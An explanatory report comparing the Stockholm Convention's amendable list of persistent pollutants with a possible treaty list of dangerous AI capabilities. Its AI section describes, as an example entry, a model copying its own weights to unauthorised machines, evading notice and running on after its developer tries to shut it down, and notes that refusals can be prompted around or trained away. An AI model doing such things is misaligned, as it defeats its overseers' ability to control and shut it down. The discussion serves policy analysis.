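# The Stockholm Convention's Revisable Chemical List as a Model for Lists of Dangerous AI Capabilities

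## What the Stockholm Convention does and what an AI capability list would be

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants is a 2001 treaty that bans or restricts a list of long-lived toxic chemicals. Its member states can add to the list without negotiating a new treaty, which makes it a possible model for a treaty on dangerous AI. Both kinds of treaty have to name what they forbid, because states would interpret a duty to avoid "dangerous chemicals" or "dangerous AI" differently, and nobody could check whether they had complied. But knowledge of what is dangerous keeps changing, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. Treaties are slow to amend, since each state normally has to ratify an amendment before it becomes binding on that state.

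### Why one country cannot control these chemicals alone

A persistent organic pollutant, or POP, is a carbon-based chemical that breaks down slowly, builds up in living things, travels far and causes harm. The insecticide DDT has all four properties. Up to half of the DDT a farmer applies can still be in the soil 10 to 15 years later, according to the chemical profiles on the Stockholm Convention's website, and it thins the eggshells of birds of prey. Animals store POPs in their fat, and predators take in the POPs in their prey, so concentrations rise at each step up the food chain. People are near the top of that chain, and mothers pass the chemicals on through breast milk, as Pamela Chasek, an editor of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, explains in a brief on the treaty (Chasek (2025), in *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*).

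Air, water and migrating animals carry POPs to places where nobody ever made or used them, including the Arctic, where scientists have found DDT residues. Another example is alpha-hexachlorocyclohexane, a by-product of the insecticide lindane. Each ton of lindane produced leaves six to ten tons of this and related by-products. The chemical lasts especially well in cold water and may build up through Arctic food webs. The treaty's preamble, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), says Arctic ecosystems and indigenous communities are particularly at risk and calls the contamination of the communities' traditional foods a public health issue.

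An Arctic government that banned all of these chemicals would stop only its own emissions. Many countries banned DDT in the 1970s, yet it has turned up since then in food from all over the world. Some of that is old residue, which no treaty can remove, but the rest depends on what other countries continue to make and spray. Arctic Portal's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* concludes that no government acting alone can protect its citizens from POPs.

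### From twelve chemicals to thirty-seven

The treaty took nine years to go from the first request to legal force. In May 1995 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme asked for an assessment of twelve chemicals. An intergovernmental forum concluded in June 1996 that the world needed a binding agreement, and the council set up a negotiating committee in February 1997. That committee met five times between June 1998 and December 2000. Governments adopted the Convention in Stockholm on 22 May 2001, and it entered into force on 17 May 2004, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification.

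Chasek sorts the original twelve, which people sometimes call the "dirty dozen", into three groups:

- eight pesticides: aldrin, chlordane, DDT, dieldrin, endrin, heptachlor, mirex and toxaphene
- two industrial chemicals: hexachlorobenzene and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)
- two unintended by-products: dioxins and furans

Negotiators could not treat all twelve chemicals alike, because a government can ban the manufacture of a pesticide, but a ban would not stop fires from producing dioxins. The Convention therefore has three lists, called annexes, and governments have a different duty under each.

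Annex A lists chemicals for elimination, such as aldrin, a soil insecticide used against termites and grasshoppers. Parties (the states and regional organisations that the treaty binds) must stop producing and using these chemicals. They may import or export them only for safe disposal or for a use that the annex still permits.

Parties must limit the production and use of chemicals in Annex B to what the annex allows. DDT is listed there rather than in Annex A because some countries still spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

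Annex C covers unintentional releases of chemicals such as dioxins, which form when waste, coal or wood burns incompletely. Parties must keep reducing these releases and eliminate them where feasible. Each Party has two years to draw up an action plan with an inventory of its sources, and four years to start requiring the best available techniques in the most polluting types of new plant, such as waste incinerators and certain metal smelters.

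A chemical can be in two annexes. Hexachlorobenzene is in both Annex A and Annex C because it was first used as a fungicide for seeds but is also a by-product of other manufacturing.

In June 2026 the Convention's website listed 37 entries: 33 in Annex A, two in Annex B and seven in Annex C. Five of the Annex C entries are also in Annex A. The three newest entries, from spring 2025, are the pesticide chlorpyrifos, a group of chlorinated paraffins, and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids. Norway and the European Union have each proposed one more, both flame retardants common in plastics, according to *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, a page from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on environmental negotiations.

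The 37 entries cover more than 37 molecules, since many entries are families of chemicals. A single entry covers 209 different PCBs. The entry for PFHxS, a fluorinated chemical used in fire-fighting foam, covers any substance that contains a particular molecular fragment and could break down into PFHxS. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the listing by selling a related chemical that breaks down into PFHxS.

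### Who is in and who is out

The Convention had 186 Parties in October 2025, according to IISD's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, showed the same number in July 2026, including the European Union. China, India, Russia and Japan are all Parties.

The United States signed the Stockholm Convention on 23 May 2001, the first day it could, but has never ratified it. Brunei, Haiti, Israel and Malaysia have also signed without ratifying, but none of them matters as much to the world's chemical trade. The United States is also the only Arctic state outside the treaty, though Arctic Portal adds that the Convention does not apply to Greenland either.

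Countries that stay out of the convention still have some contact with it. Any non-party may send observers to the meetings, and an American observer spoke on the scientific evidence at the expert committee's session in October 2025. A Party may export a listed chemical to a non-party for a permitted use only if the non-party certifies each year what it will use the chemical for and that it will minimise releases. These trade rules put some pressure on non-parties, but they don't cover what a non-party makes and uses at home.

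### The fixed text and the changeable annexes

The Convention can keep adding chemicals because its parts change under different rules.

The articles contain the duties, the institutions and the procedure for adding a chemical. Besides following the bans and restrictions, Parties must manage stockpiles and waste, write national plans, and report how much of each listed chemical they produce and trade. Richer Parties must help poorer ones pay. One duty also covers chemicals that are not on the list. A Party that already assesses new pesticides or industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of preventing new ones that have the characteristics of a POP. Without that rule, companies could sell a new POP freely until the Parties listed it.

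Changing an article is slow. The Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all members, adopts the amendment, and then each Party decides whether to ratify it. Under Article 21, in the Centre for International Law text, the amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the Parties have accepted it, and only for those Parties. With 186 Parties, that requires 140 acceptances. The original treaty took almost three years to get its first fifty.

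The Conference adopts additions to Annexes A, B and C by the same voting rule as amendments to the articles, but they take effect differently. One year after the United Nations Secretary-General notifies the Parties, an addition binds every Party that has not objected in writing, except those that declared on joining that they would accept each addition separately. Most governments therefore have to object to avoid being bound, whereas an ordinary amendment binds only those that accept it. Every ordinary meeting of the Conference from the fourth, in 2009, to the twelfth, in 2025, added at least one chemical.

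The criteria for listing a chemical are in annexes, but they belong with the fixed part of the treaty because the Parties can change them only by consensus, which any one Party can block. Annex D sets out the tests for persistence, build-up, long-distance travel and harm, and Annexes E and F set out what the later stages of expert review must consider. If the Parties agree to a change, it applies to all of them from a set date, with no ratification and no way to opt out. It is therefore harder to change the tests than to add a chemical that meets them. That seems sensible, because a state joining in 2001 knew what kind of chemicals it would later have to give up, even though it could not know which ones.

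Because the Convention's list can be revised, the Parties were able to add PFOS to Annex B in 2009 and later add PFHxS, a related chemical, to Annex A. PFHxS had replaced PFOS in many products but turned out to have the same harmful properties.

Making chemicals easy to add also creates more work for governments. Each new chemical requires another inventory, another revision of the national plan and the handling of another kind of waste, and Chasek reports that developing countries in particular are struggling to keep up. Enforcement has also lagged. The treaty called for a procedure on non-compliance "as soon as practicable", but the Parties did not agree on one until 2023. The procedure is meant to help governments that fall behind and will not hold them to account.

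Still, levels of the original POPs in air and in people have fallen and either continue to fall or remain low, according to the Convention's second effectiveness evaluation, which Chasek cites. It is less clear how much of the decline the treaty caused, since some national restrictions came before it. Among the newer chemicals, some levels have begun to fall, but others are flat or rising.

### What an AI capability list would be

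A capability list is an agreed list of things AI systems must not be able to do, or may do only under stated controls. A capability here is something a system can do, whether or not it has ever done it. People might want such a list because of how developers make AI models. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a vast amount of text and many kinds of task. They don't program its abilities one by one, so they test it afterward to find out what it can do, and the tests sometimes miss things.

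One entry on the list might cover help with making biological weapons. The worry is that a system could guide someone without specialist training through work that now takes an expert. The entry would need a capability threshold, meaning the measured or expected level of ability at which the rule begins to apply. For example, the rule might apply if novices with the system's help get much further in a planning exercise than novices with only a search engine. A criterion such as "knows biology" would be too broad, because it would also cover textbooks and any model useful to a vaccine laboratory.

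The other example is self-replication without authorisation. A model is a large file of weights, and it can run wherever someone has the file and enough computing power. A system with this capability could copy its weights to machines nobody had given it, start itself up and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. This takes several skills, including breaking into or renting computers and avoiding notice. A test might look at each skill separately, or set the whole task in a sealed-off network and see how far the system gets.

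Both examples can be worded as a ban on a use or a ban on a capability. A use ban forbids anyone to use AI to help make a biological weapon. The capable system stays legal, and a breach happens only when somebody uses it that way, so proving a breach requires evidence of what someone did. A capability ban forbids anyone to build or run a model that can give such help above the threshold. The developer is in breach even if no user ever asks for that help, and proving it requires a test of what the model could do.

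Self-replication shows how easily a capability can be confused with an act. Replicating "without authorisation" is an act. Engineers copy models between machines every day with permission, and a system that can do this for them may have most of the skills it would need to copy itself without permission. A ban on the capability might therefore prohibit a system that a ban on the act would allow. The term "red line", common in discussions of AI treaties, means a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use judged too dangerous to permit, so a list of red lines is not necessarily a list of capabilities.

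The second half of the definition falls between the two bans and covers capabilities that a system may have only under stated controls. For example, a model with advanced biology skills might be lawful if the developer guards the weights against theft and gives access only to vetted researchers.

An AI capability list would also face a problem that has no real counterpart in pesticides. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the dangerous capability. Users can sometimes get around the refusals through prompting, and someone who has the model's weights can often train the refusals away. An entry would have to specify whether it applies to the model with its refusals in place or with them removed.

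## How a chemical is reviewed and added to the list

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, a government proposes a chemical, experts review it in three stages, and the Conference of the Parties decides whether to list it. The secretariat's *Overview and Mandate* divides this procedure into five steps. The insecticide chlorpyrifos took a little over three years from its first review to its listing, while a group of industrial chemicals called short-chain chlorinated paraffins took more than ten.

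### Who proposes and who reviews

Only a Party can propose a chemical. Environmental groups, manufacturers and the United States, which is not a Party, may attend the meetings and send in information. Other Parties and the secretariat may help a government prepare its proposal, which should make it possible for small countries to propose chemicals too. But the three proposals before the experts in September 2026 came from Norway, the European Union and Switzerland.

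A proposal has to identify the chemical and give evidence that it lasts in the environment, builds up in living things, travels far from its source and does harm. The secretariat checks only that the proposal contains this information, then sends it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee.

The Committee has 31 members, all experts in assessing or managing chemicals. Governments nominate them, and the Conference appoints them, spreading the seats across the five regional groups of the United Nations. Membership rotates, and 11 members were new at the autumn 2025 session. Observers can also speak in the debates, and IISD counted 109 of them at that session.

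Committee members must try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt a recommendation. The Committee has rarely voted, but it advanced the insecticide endosulfan by majority vote at every stage from 2008 onwards. The Committee meets once a year and normally takes a chemical through one stage per meeting, so putting off a decision delays the review by at least a year.

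### Screening under Annex D

The first stage is a check against the criteria in Annex D. Three of the four properties have numerical tests, and each of these tests has an alternative for chemicals it doesn't suit.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify review |
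| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, if there are no such data, log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if models or chemical properties are the evidence and the chemical moves mainly through air | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data suggesting that transport has happened |
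| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data pointing to it |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to disappear. If a chemical has a half-life of six months in soil, a quarter of it is left after a year and a sixteenth after two. The figure for air is shorter, at two days, but a wind of 30 kilometres an hour covers more than 1,400 kilometres in that time.

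The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in an animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. At a factor of 5,000, a fish in water containing one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per litre would hold 5,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. This factor covers only the chemical the fish absorbs from the water, while the bioaccumulation factor also includes the chemical it takes in from food.

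Kow is a laboratory substitute for these measurements. A chemist mixes the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, and compares its concentration in each. The scale is logarithmic, so a log Kow of 5 means the concentration is 100,000 times higher in the octanol than in the water.

Article 8 requires the Committee to apply these criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", so a soil half-life of five months does not automatically rule a chemical out. This flexibility can also lead to disputes about what a criterion means. UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, may reach remote places inside drifting plastic debris or seabirds, and members argued over whether that counted as long-range transport. They passed UV-328 at screening in January 2021, decided to write guidance on the question, and agreed a year later that the chemical warranted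 global action, as IISD reported.

If the Committee finds that a chemical does not meet the criteria, it sets the proposal aside. Any Party may resubmit it with new arguments. If the Committee rejects it again, the Party can challenge that decision before the Conference, which may order the review to go ahead. The Conference must base such an order on the Annex D criteria and consider the Committee's evaluation, so it cannot waive the criteria.

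### The risk profile and scientific uncertainty

A chemical that passes the screening appears to be a POP. The Committee then prepares a risk profile to decide whether the chemical calls for global action. Parties and observers submit the information listed in Annex E, such as how much of the chemical is produced and where, how it enters the environment, how it affects living things, and how much of it people and wildlife take in. A working group drafts the profile between meetings and collects comments on it.

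The Committee then decides whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm to people or the environment that warrants global action. A chemical can be poisonous where farmers spray it and detectable in the Arctic without being likely to hurt anything there. Screening treats transport and harm as separate properties, but the risk profile has to show that the transport is likely to lead to the harm, and proposals tend to get stuck at this step.

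Article 8 says of this stage that "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." The Conference must also decide on listings "in a precautionary manner" and take scientific uncertainty into account. But the treaty doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A member may not reject a chemical merely because the science is incomplete but can still argue that the evidence so far doesn't show that harm is likely, and in practice the two positions are hard to tell apart.

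Under Article 8, the Committee then either moves the proposal forward or sets it aside. If the Committee sets it aside, a Party can ask the Conference to have the Committee collect more information for up to a year and reconsider. If the Committee sets the proposal aside again, the Party can challenge the decision, and the Conference can order the next stage to begin.

The Committee also regularly defers decisions to its next meeting, an option that Article 8 does not mention. According to the POPs Review Committee's *Dechlorane Plus draft risk management evaluation*, the Committee deferred its decision on Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, in January 2021 and approved the risk profile a year later. Deferral is less severe than rejection, but the proposing government cannot appeal it under Article 8, which allows appeals only for proposals that the Committee has set aside. The article also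 puts no limit on how often the Committee may defer.

### Control measures and the recommendation

Once the Committee has agreed that global action is warranted, it prepares a risk management evaluation, using the information described in Annex F. It considers which controls would work and what they would cost, whether safer alternatives exist and whether poorer countries could get them. It also looks at the effects on health, farming and the wider economy, and what to do with old stocks and waste. It considers costs only after deciding that the chemical is dangerous enough to need controls, so the expense of a ban is not a reason to call the chemical safe.

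The evaluation depends heavily on the information governments and companies choose to send. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, complained in 2025 that several countries had looked into their own uses of a chemical only after the Committee had finished its work, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information in time. The Committee uses the risk profile and this evaluation to recommend whether the Conference should consider listing the chemical, in which annexes, and with what exemptions.

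### The decision by the Conference

The Conference makes the final decision and may depart from the recommendation. The secretariat must send Parties the text of a proposed listing at least six months before the meeting. This leaves little time, because the Committee meets in autumn and the Conference usually meets in spring, every second year. In 2024, the Committee finished on 27 September for a Conference that opened on 28 April the following year, so the secretariat had about a month to send the text. Missing the deadline could have delayed the listings by two years.

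Like Committee members, the Parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, the Conference can, as a last resort, add a chemical by a three-quarters majority of the Parties present and voting. Only votes for and against count. If 160 Parties voted, a listing would need 120 votes, so 41 Parties could block it. The European Union can cast its member states' votes as a bloc unless any of them votes individually.

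By IISD's count, the Conference had listed all 22 POPs that the Committee had recommended by October 2025. One explanation is that governments defer to the science. Another is that governments nominate the Committee's members, so chemicals that would face strong opposition at the Conference face it earlier, in the Committee. The Conference has also softened some listings with exemptions that the Committee had not recommended, which makes it easier to list every recommended chemical.

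The possibility of a vote probably matters even when nobody calls one. The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires consensus for each addition to its list, so one state can block an addition. Its Parties first considered chrysotile asbestos in 2006 and still could not agree to list it in 2022, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022).

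Under the Stockholm Convention, a listing takes effect one year after the United Nations notifies the Parties. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) gives the dates for the seven rounds of amendments from 2009 to 2022. Each round took effect between fifteen and twenty months after the Conference closed, so the notice went out three and a half to seven and a half months after the meeting.

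### Chlorpyrifos, step by step

Chlorpyrifos passed screening at the Committee's meeting of 24–28 January 2022. The Committee deferred the draft risk profile at its meeting of 26–30 September 2022. According to IISD, some members did not accept that the insecticide's long-range transport would lead to harm, and some questioned how severe the effects were. The Committee adopted the profile in October 2023.

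The risk management evaluation took another year. In September 2024, the Committee recommended listing chlorpyrifos (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). The Conference added it to Annex A at its session of 28 April to 9 May 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025).

The process took three years and three months from screening to listing. If the notice took as long as in earlier rounds, the listing would take effect between late August and late December 2026, more than four and a half years after screening. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the proposal before the Committee saw it.

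Compared with other chemicals, chlorpyrifos seems to have taken a fairly typical amount of time, despite the deferral. Endosulfan passed screening in 2008, and the Conference listed it in April 2011. Dechlorane Plus took from 2019 to 2023. In 2019 the Committee recommended listing PFHxS, the fluorinated chemical from fire-fighting foam, but the pandemic delayed the Conference until June 2022. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins took the longest of these. The Committee agreed to draft their risk profile in 2006 and came back to them several times, but recommended listing them only in 2016. The Conference listed them in 2017.

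### The proposal that stalled in 2025

Chlorinated dioxins have been in Annex C since 2001. Switzerland proposed adding brominated dioxins and furans, including those that also contain chlorine. Nobody is known to make these chemicals on purpose. They form when people burn waste containing brominated flame retardants, for example, and have been found in children's toys, according to the UK government's *Further background information* (2026). They passed screening in September 2024, and theirs was the only draft risk profile before the Committee at its 21st meeting, from 29 September to 3 October 2025.

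The group was difficult to assess because up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible and scientists have data on only some of them. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member who drafted the profile, had filled gaps by "read-across", inferring a chemical's toxicity from that of similar chemicals. Supporters thought this reasonable because the brominated kinds act on the same receptor in the body as the chlorinated ones. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, called the information fragmented and said that read-across could introduce uncertainty. An American observer suggested keeping only the variants with at least four chlorine or bromine atoms, for which the evidence was strongest.

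On the last day, many members wanted to move to the next stage. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the opponents for evidence that the chemicals failed the criteria. Xiao and the members from India and the Maldives answered that they found the evidence in favour unconvincing. In effect, the two sides disagreed about who had to prove what, and the treaty's sentence on scientific certainty did not settle the question. Three members could not have blocked a two-thirds majority on their own, but the Committee deferred the profile.

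Accounts differ on how much the members had agreed. The BRS Secretariat (2025), which serves the Stockholm Convention and two sister treaties, announced that the chemicals met all the criteria for POPs and that the members lacked consensus only on whether global controls were warranted. In IISD's more detailed account, members also disagreed on whether the chemicals met the criteria for long-range transport and harm to human health.

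In March 2026, the UK government invited comments on a revised draft, which was on the agenda for the Committee's 22nd meeting, from 21 to 25 September 2026. Even approval there would come too late for the next Conference, in Panama City in April 2027, because the Committee would still have to write the risk management evaluation. The earliest realistic date for a listing is therefore the following Conference, in 2029. IISD noted that the Panama meeting will be the first since 2009 with no new chemicals to consider.

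### Listing a family of chemicals

Large groups of chemicals are harder to review, but listing a whole group makes it harder for a manufacturer to evade the listing by switching to a close chemical relative. The PFHxS entry, for example, covers the acid, including its branched forms; its salts; and substances containing the fragment C6F13SO2 that could break down into it.

The third part defines the chemicals it covers by what they turn into, so it can include one that nobody has made yet. But this also means that a customs officer or factory manager can't look up every covered substance by name. The Committee therefore keeps lists of examples for several of these families and has to revise them as chemists identify more substances.

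An entry that covers a family of chemicals still leaves out related ones. The 2017 entry for short-chain chlorinated paraffins covers chains of 10 to 13 carbon atoms. Chains of 14 to 17 remained outside the treaty until the Conference listed them in 2025, after a separate review. Similarly, the entry for PFOS did not cover PFHxS, which the Conference listed thirteen years later.

The same thing is happening with flame retardants. The Conference listed decaBDE in 2017, and industry turned to a substitute, DBDPE, according to ChemRadar's *POPRC-22 of the Stockholm Convention to Focus on Brominated Flame Retardants* (2026). DBDPE is one of the two new chemicals up for screening in September 2026. If it passes every stage at the first attempt, the Conference could list it in 2029, twelve years after decaBDE.

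## How exemptions and opt-outs limit a listing

Adding a chemical to Annex A or B rarely stops every use of it everywhere. The Conference can write permitted uses into the entry, and a Party can refuse to be bound by the entry. A permitted use is either a specific exemption, which allows continued production or use for a named purpose for a limited time, or an acceptable purpose, which has no fixed end date and is available only in Annex B. Laboratories need neither, because the bans do not cover the small quantities used in research.

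### Specific exemptions

When the Conference lists a chemical, it decides which exemptions to offer. Under Article 4 (Centre for International Law text), a government that wants an exemption notifies the secretariat in writing. The secretariat keeps a public register of the exemptions, the Parties using each one and the expiry dates. A registered Party must still minimize human exposure and releases.

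A registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect. A Party that needs longer must submit a report justifying its request, and the Conference can then extend the exemption by up to five years. South Korea obtained an extension in 2025 for fire-fighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS, two fluorinated chemicals. It had decided to replace the foams but had not finished planning how. Many other Parties had reservations about the request, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but the Conference moved the expiry date from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2030, a year less than South Korea had first asked for. The original date was five years after the PFOA listing took effect in South Korea, which had accepted it later than most Parties. A Party that accepts a listing late can therefore keep its exemptions for longer than the others.

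The Conference can also write a longer period into the annex from the start. For example, the Stockholm Convention's revised text (2019) allows the flame retardant decaBDE in some vehicle parts until the vehicles go out of service or until 2036, whichever comes first. IPEN (2025), an international network of groups campaigning against toxic chemicals, argues that no exemption should initially last longer than the five years in Article 4.

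Once no Party is registered for an exemption, no Party can register for it again. A note to the Stockholm Convention's annexes records that this rule had closed the exemptions for aldrin, chlordane, dieldrin, heptachlor, hexachlorobenzene and mirex by 17 May 2009, five years after the treaty took effect. The rule later closed several exemptions for PFOS, including those for carpets, clothing and packaging, according to the UK government's text of the amendments. A government that wanted to allow one of these uses again would have to persuade the Conference to amend the annex.

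### Acceptable purposes

A Party can register for an acceptable purpose whenever it decides it needs to. Zimbabwe, for example, joined the treaty in 2012 and registered for DDT only in 2018. The registration has no expiry date, but the use is subject to conditions and a regular review of whether anyone still needs it.

Only two chemicals, DDT and PFOS, have acceptable purposes. Parties may still use PFOS to make insect baits against leaf-cutting ants on farms. Every four years, they must report on their progress in eliminating PFOS, and the Conference reviews the need for it.

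### DDT and malaria

Negotiators put DDT in Annex B because some countries had no other safe, effective and affordable way to control malaria. Health workers spray it on the inside walls and ceilings of houses, and it keeps killing mosquitoes that land there long after spraying. The Convention permits DDT only for controlling insects that carry disease, so farmers may not spray it on crops. Until 2016, India also used it against sandflies, which spread the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis.

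A government that wants to make or use DDT adds its name to a separate DDT Register. It doesn't need approval, but it must follow World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines and may use DDT only if it has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. WHO treats DDT as a last resort. Because the annex refers to WHO's guidelines rather than copying them, WHO can tighten the conditions without a treaty amendment.

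Every three years, each country using DDT must report to the secretariat and WHO how much it used, under what conditions, and how this fits its plan for controlling disease. At least every three years, the Conference must also consult WHO and review whether DDT is still needed. An expert group prepares these reviews. In 2025, the Conference concluded that DDT was still justified for malaria control, but only in a few settings. The expert group planned to meet again in September 2026, before the next review in 2027, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*.

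The most recent figures, for 2023, come from van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025), in *DDT*. Eight of the ten authors belong to the expert group, so they are partly judging their own work.

| | Peak since 2004 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 6,269 tonnes (2005) | 309 tonnes |
| Use | 6,170 tonnes (2008) | 369 tonnes |

Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used DDT in 2023. India was by far the largest user for most of the period and accounts for most of the decline in use. Use elsewhere has recently been low but steady. India is the only remaining producer, and it told the expert group that it would stop using DDT in April 2025 but continue exporting it. Eight of the 21 countries that joined the Register have withdrawn.

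The case for keeping the exemption is that some malaria programmes would protect fewer people without it. Van den Berg and colleagues estimate that spraying with the newest insecticides costs 16 to 24 per cent more per person protected than spraying with DDT. A programme with a fixed budget would therefore protect roughly 14 to 20 per cent fewer people. In 2023 the world spent $4 billion on malaria, less than half of what WHO's targets required. These figures don't measure how many lives DDT saves, since some people who missed out on spraying would still have insecticide-treated bed nets.

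Pyrethroid insecticides cost less than DDT, but South Africa's main malaria mosquito is highly resistant to them, according to the government's case for DDT on People's Assembly, a website that follows the country's parliament. South Africa uses different insecticides, including DDT, in different places to slow the spread of resistance.

Spraying houses with DDT exposes the people who live in them. WHO found that exposure in some areas exceeded levels of potential concern, especially for unborn children, breastfed infants and the workers who do the spraying. Mosquitoes also become resistant to DDT. Ethiopia switched to another insecticide in 2009 for this reason, and there are signs of resistance across southern Africa. In some mosquitoes, resistance to DDT comes with resistance to pyrethroids, so alternating between the two doesn't help.

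Critics also argue that countries are under little pressure to switch from DDT, and the Register partly supports this. Ethiopia banned DDT in 2010 but is still registered, while Eswatini and Uganda stay on the Register to keep DDT available for emergencies. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 without registering. The number of spraying products that WHO has approved for quality and safety rose from 15 in 2004 to 29 in 2024, so the main obstacle for countries still using DDT now seems to be the price of alternatives, not a lack of them. An expiry date would not make the alternatives cheaper, but earlier help might have ended DDT use sooner. The expert group did not begin consulting registered countries individually about phasing out DDT until 2022, and five have withdrawn since then.

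### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Exemptions also make it easier for governments to agree to list chemicals that their industries still use. The 2019 listing of PFOA exempted fire-fighting foams that contain it, which Chasek reports would cost an estimated $80 billion to replace. According to IISD, the Review Committee recommended listing the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus and the plastic additive UV-328 in 2022, with exemptions for some uses that had no safe alternative, including vehicle spare parts. A government could then support the listings without preventing people from repairing older cars. The Conference listed both chemicals in 2023.

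Many governments ask for more exemptions once a chemical reaches the Conference. In 2025, Parties sought them for chlorpyrifos on various crops, citing food security. Others objected that these requests bypassed the Committee's scientific review. The final entry allows chlorpyrifos for particular combinations of crop and pest, and against locusts, cattle ticks and termites. The entry for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, listed at the same meeting, allows exemptions until as late as 2041 for some ammunition and defence equipment.

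The original listing of UV-328 had no exemption for its use in aircraft sealing tape and adhesives. The Committee had expected manufacturers to have replacements before the listing took effect, but they did not, and several countries were waiting for aircraft that contained the chemical. Ethiopia proposed an exemption, and the Conference added one in 2025, the first time it had reopened a listing to do so. The exemption covers use but not production, expires by the end of 2030 and requires annual reports from any Party using it.

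In a submission before the meeting, IPEN and the Alaskan environmental health group ACAT (2025) called the proposal a "dangerous precedent". Even governments that supported the proposal worried that companies would ignore the Committee's review if they could win an exemption afterwards. The Conference therefore strongly urged Parties not to add exemptions this way again, but that request doesn't bind later meetings.

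### Opting out and opting in

A Party opts out by objecting in writing during the year before a listing takes effect. It can withdraw the objection at any time, and the listing then binds it. Until then, it counts as a non-party for that chemical under the treaty's trade rules, so to import the chemical from a Party, it must give the yearly certification required of non-parties.

The United Nations treaty record lists these opt-outs as of March 2026. HBCD is a flame retardant used in polystyrene insulation, while dicofol and methoxychlor are pesticides.

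| Party | Listing refused | Notice given | Notice withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | All the 2009 additions | August 2010 | December 2016 |
| New Zealand | HBCD | August 2014 | December 2016 |
| Serbia | HBCD | August 2014 | July 2017 |
| European Union | HBCD | November 2014 | April 2016 |
| Japan | Dicofol | November 2020 | October 2023 |
| Japan | PFOA | November 2020 | February 2025 |
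| Japan | PFHxS | October 2023 | No |
| Singapore | Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | December 2024 | No |
| United Kingdom | Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| Thailand | Dechlorane Plus, UV-328 | February 2025 | No |
| European Union, Norway, Ethiopia | UV-328 | February 2025 | No |

Most of the older opt-outs were delays rather than permanent refusals. The European Union, for instance, needed time to change its own rules on HBCD. It first promised to accept the listing by August 2015, then missed that date by eight months. Five of the six Parties that opted out of the UV-328 listing gave notice in the last week before it took effect on 26 February 2025. The aircraft exemption may allow some of them to withdraw their notices, but it could not take effect before October 2026.

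Other Parties chose on joining to be bound by a new listing only if they opt in. The record names eighteen of them:

- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Bahrain, Bangladesh, China, India, Micronesia, South Korea, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu
- the Americas: Argentina, Canada, Guatemala and Venezuela
- Europe: Moldova, Russia and Slovenia
- Africa: Botswana and Mauritius

Fewer than a tenth of the Parties have to opt in to new listings, but they include some of the world's largest economies. If one of these governments does nothing, the listing never binds it. Australia had not accepted any of the additions made since 2009, so the treaty required it to control only the original twelve chemicals. China accepted the 2009 additions at the end of 2013 but did not accept those from 2015 and 2017 until 2023. It had not accepted the listings of PFOA or PFHxS.

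India accepted several listings together in December 2020 but left out PFOS and endosulfan. Of the eighteen, only South Korea and Slovenia had accepted the PFHxS listing. Each new ban therefore covers far fewer countries than the treaty has Parties.

### Whether listing has reduced these chemicals

DDT provides the clearest evidence of a fall in production and use, but the treaty explains only part of that fall. Ethiopia stopped using DDT because mosquitoes had become resistant, and resistance also contributed to the decline in India. Still, the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that helps poorer countries carry out the Convention, paid for part of the Indian manufacturer's shift from DDT to bed nets and other alternatives. Van den Berg and colleagues consider the fund's support pivotal to the phase-out, though one of them works for the treaty's secretariat.

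DDT levels in air and people also fell between 2000 and 2019, which fits the wider decline in the original POPs found in the Convention's second effectiveness evaluation. But national bans came before the treaty, and today's levels partly reflect old releases from factories and farms, so the timing of a decline doesn't show what caused it. Some of the chemicals that replaced POPs are also being found at high levels, according to Down To Earth's *DDT levels have declined in humans, environment since 2004* (2024), so a drop in a listed chemical doesn't always mean less pollution overall.

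Evidence on emissions is weaker because many governments don't supply the data. In 2025, the Conference was still urging Parties to submit national reports due in August 2022. Many Parties were also seriously concerned about missing the treaty's PCB deadlines, which require them to stop using equipment containing PCBs by 2025 and deal safely with the waste by 2028. IPEN points out that governments often cannot tell which products contain a POP, so they may not know how much is still in use or will become waste.

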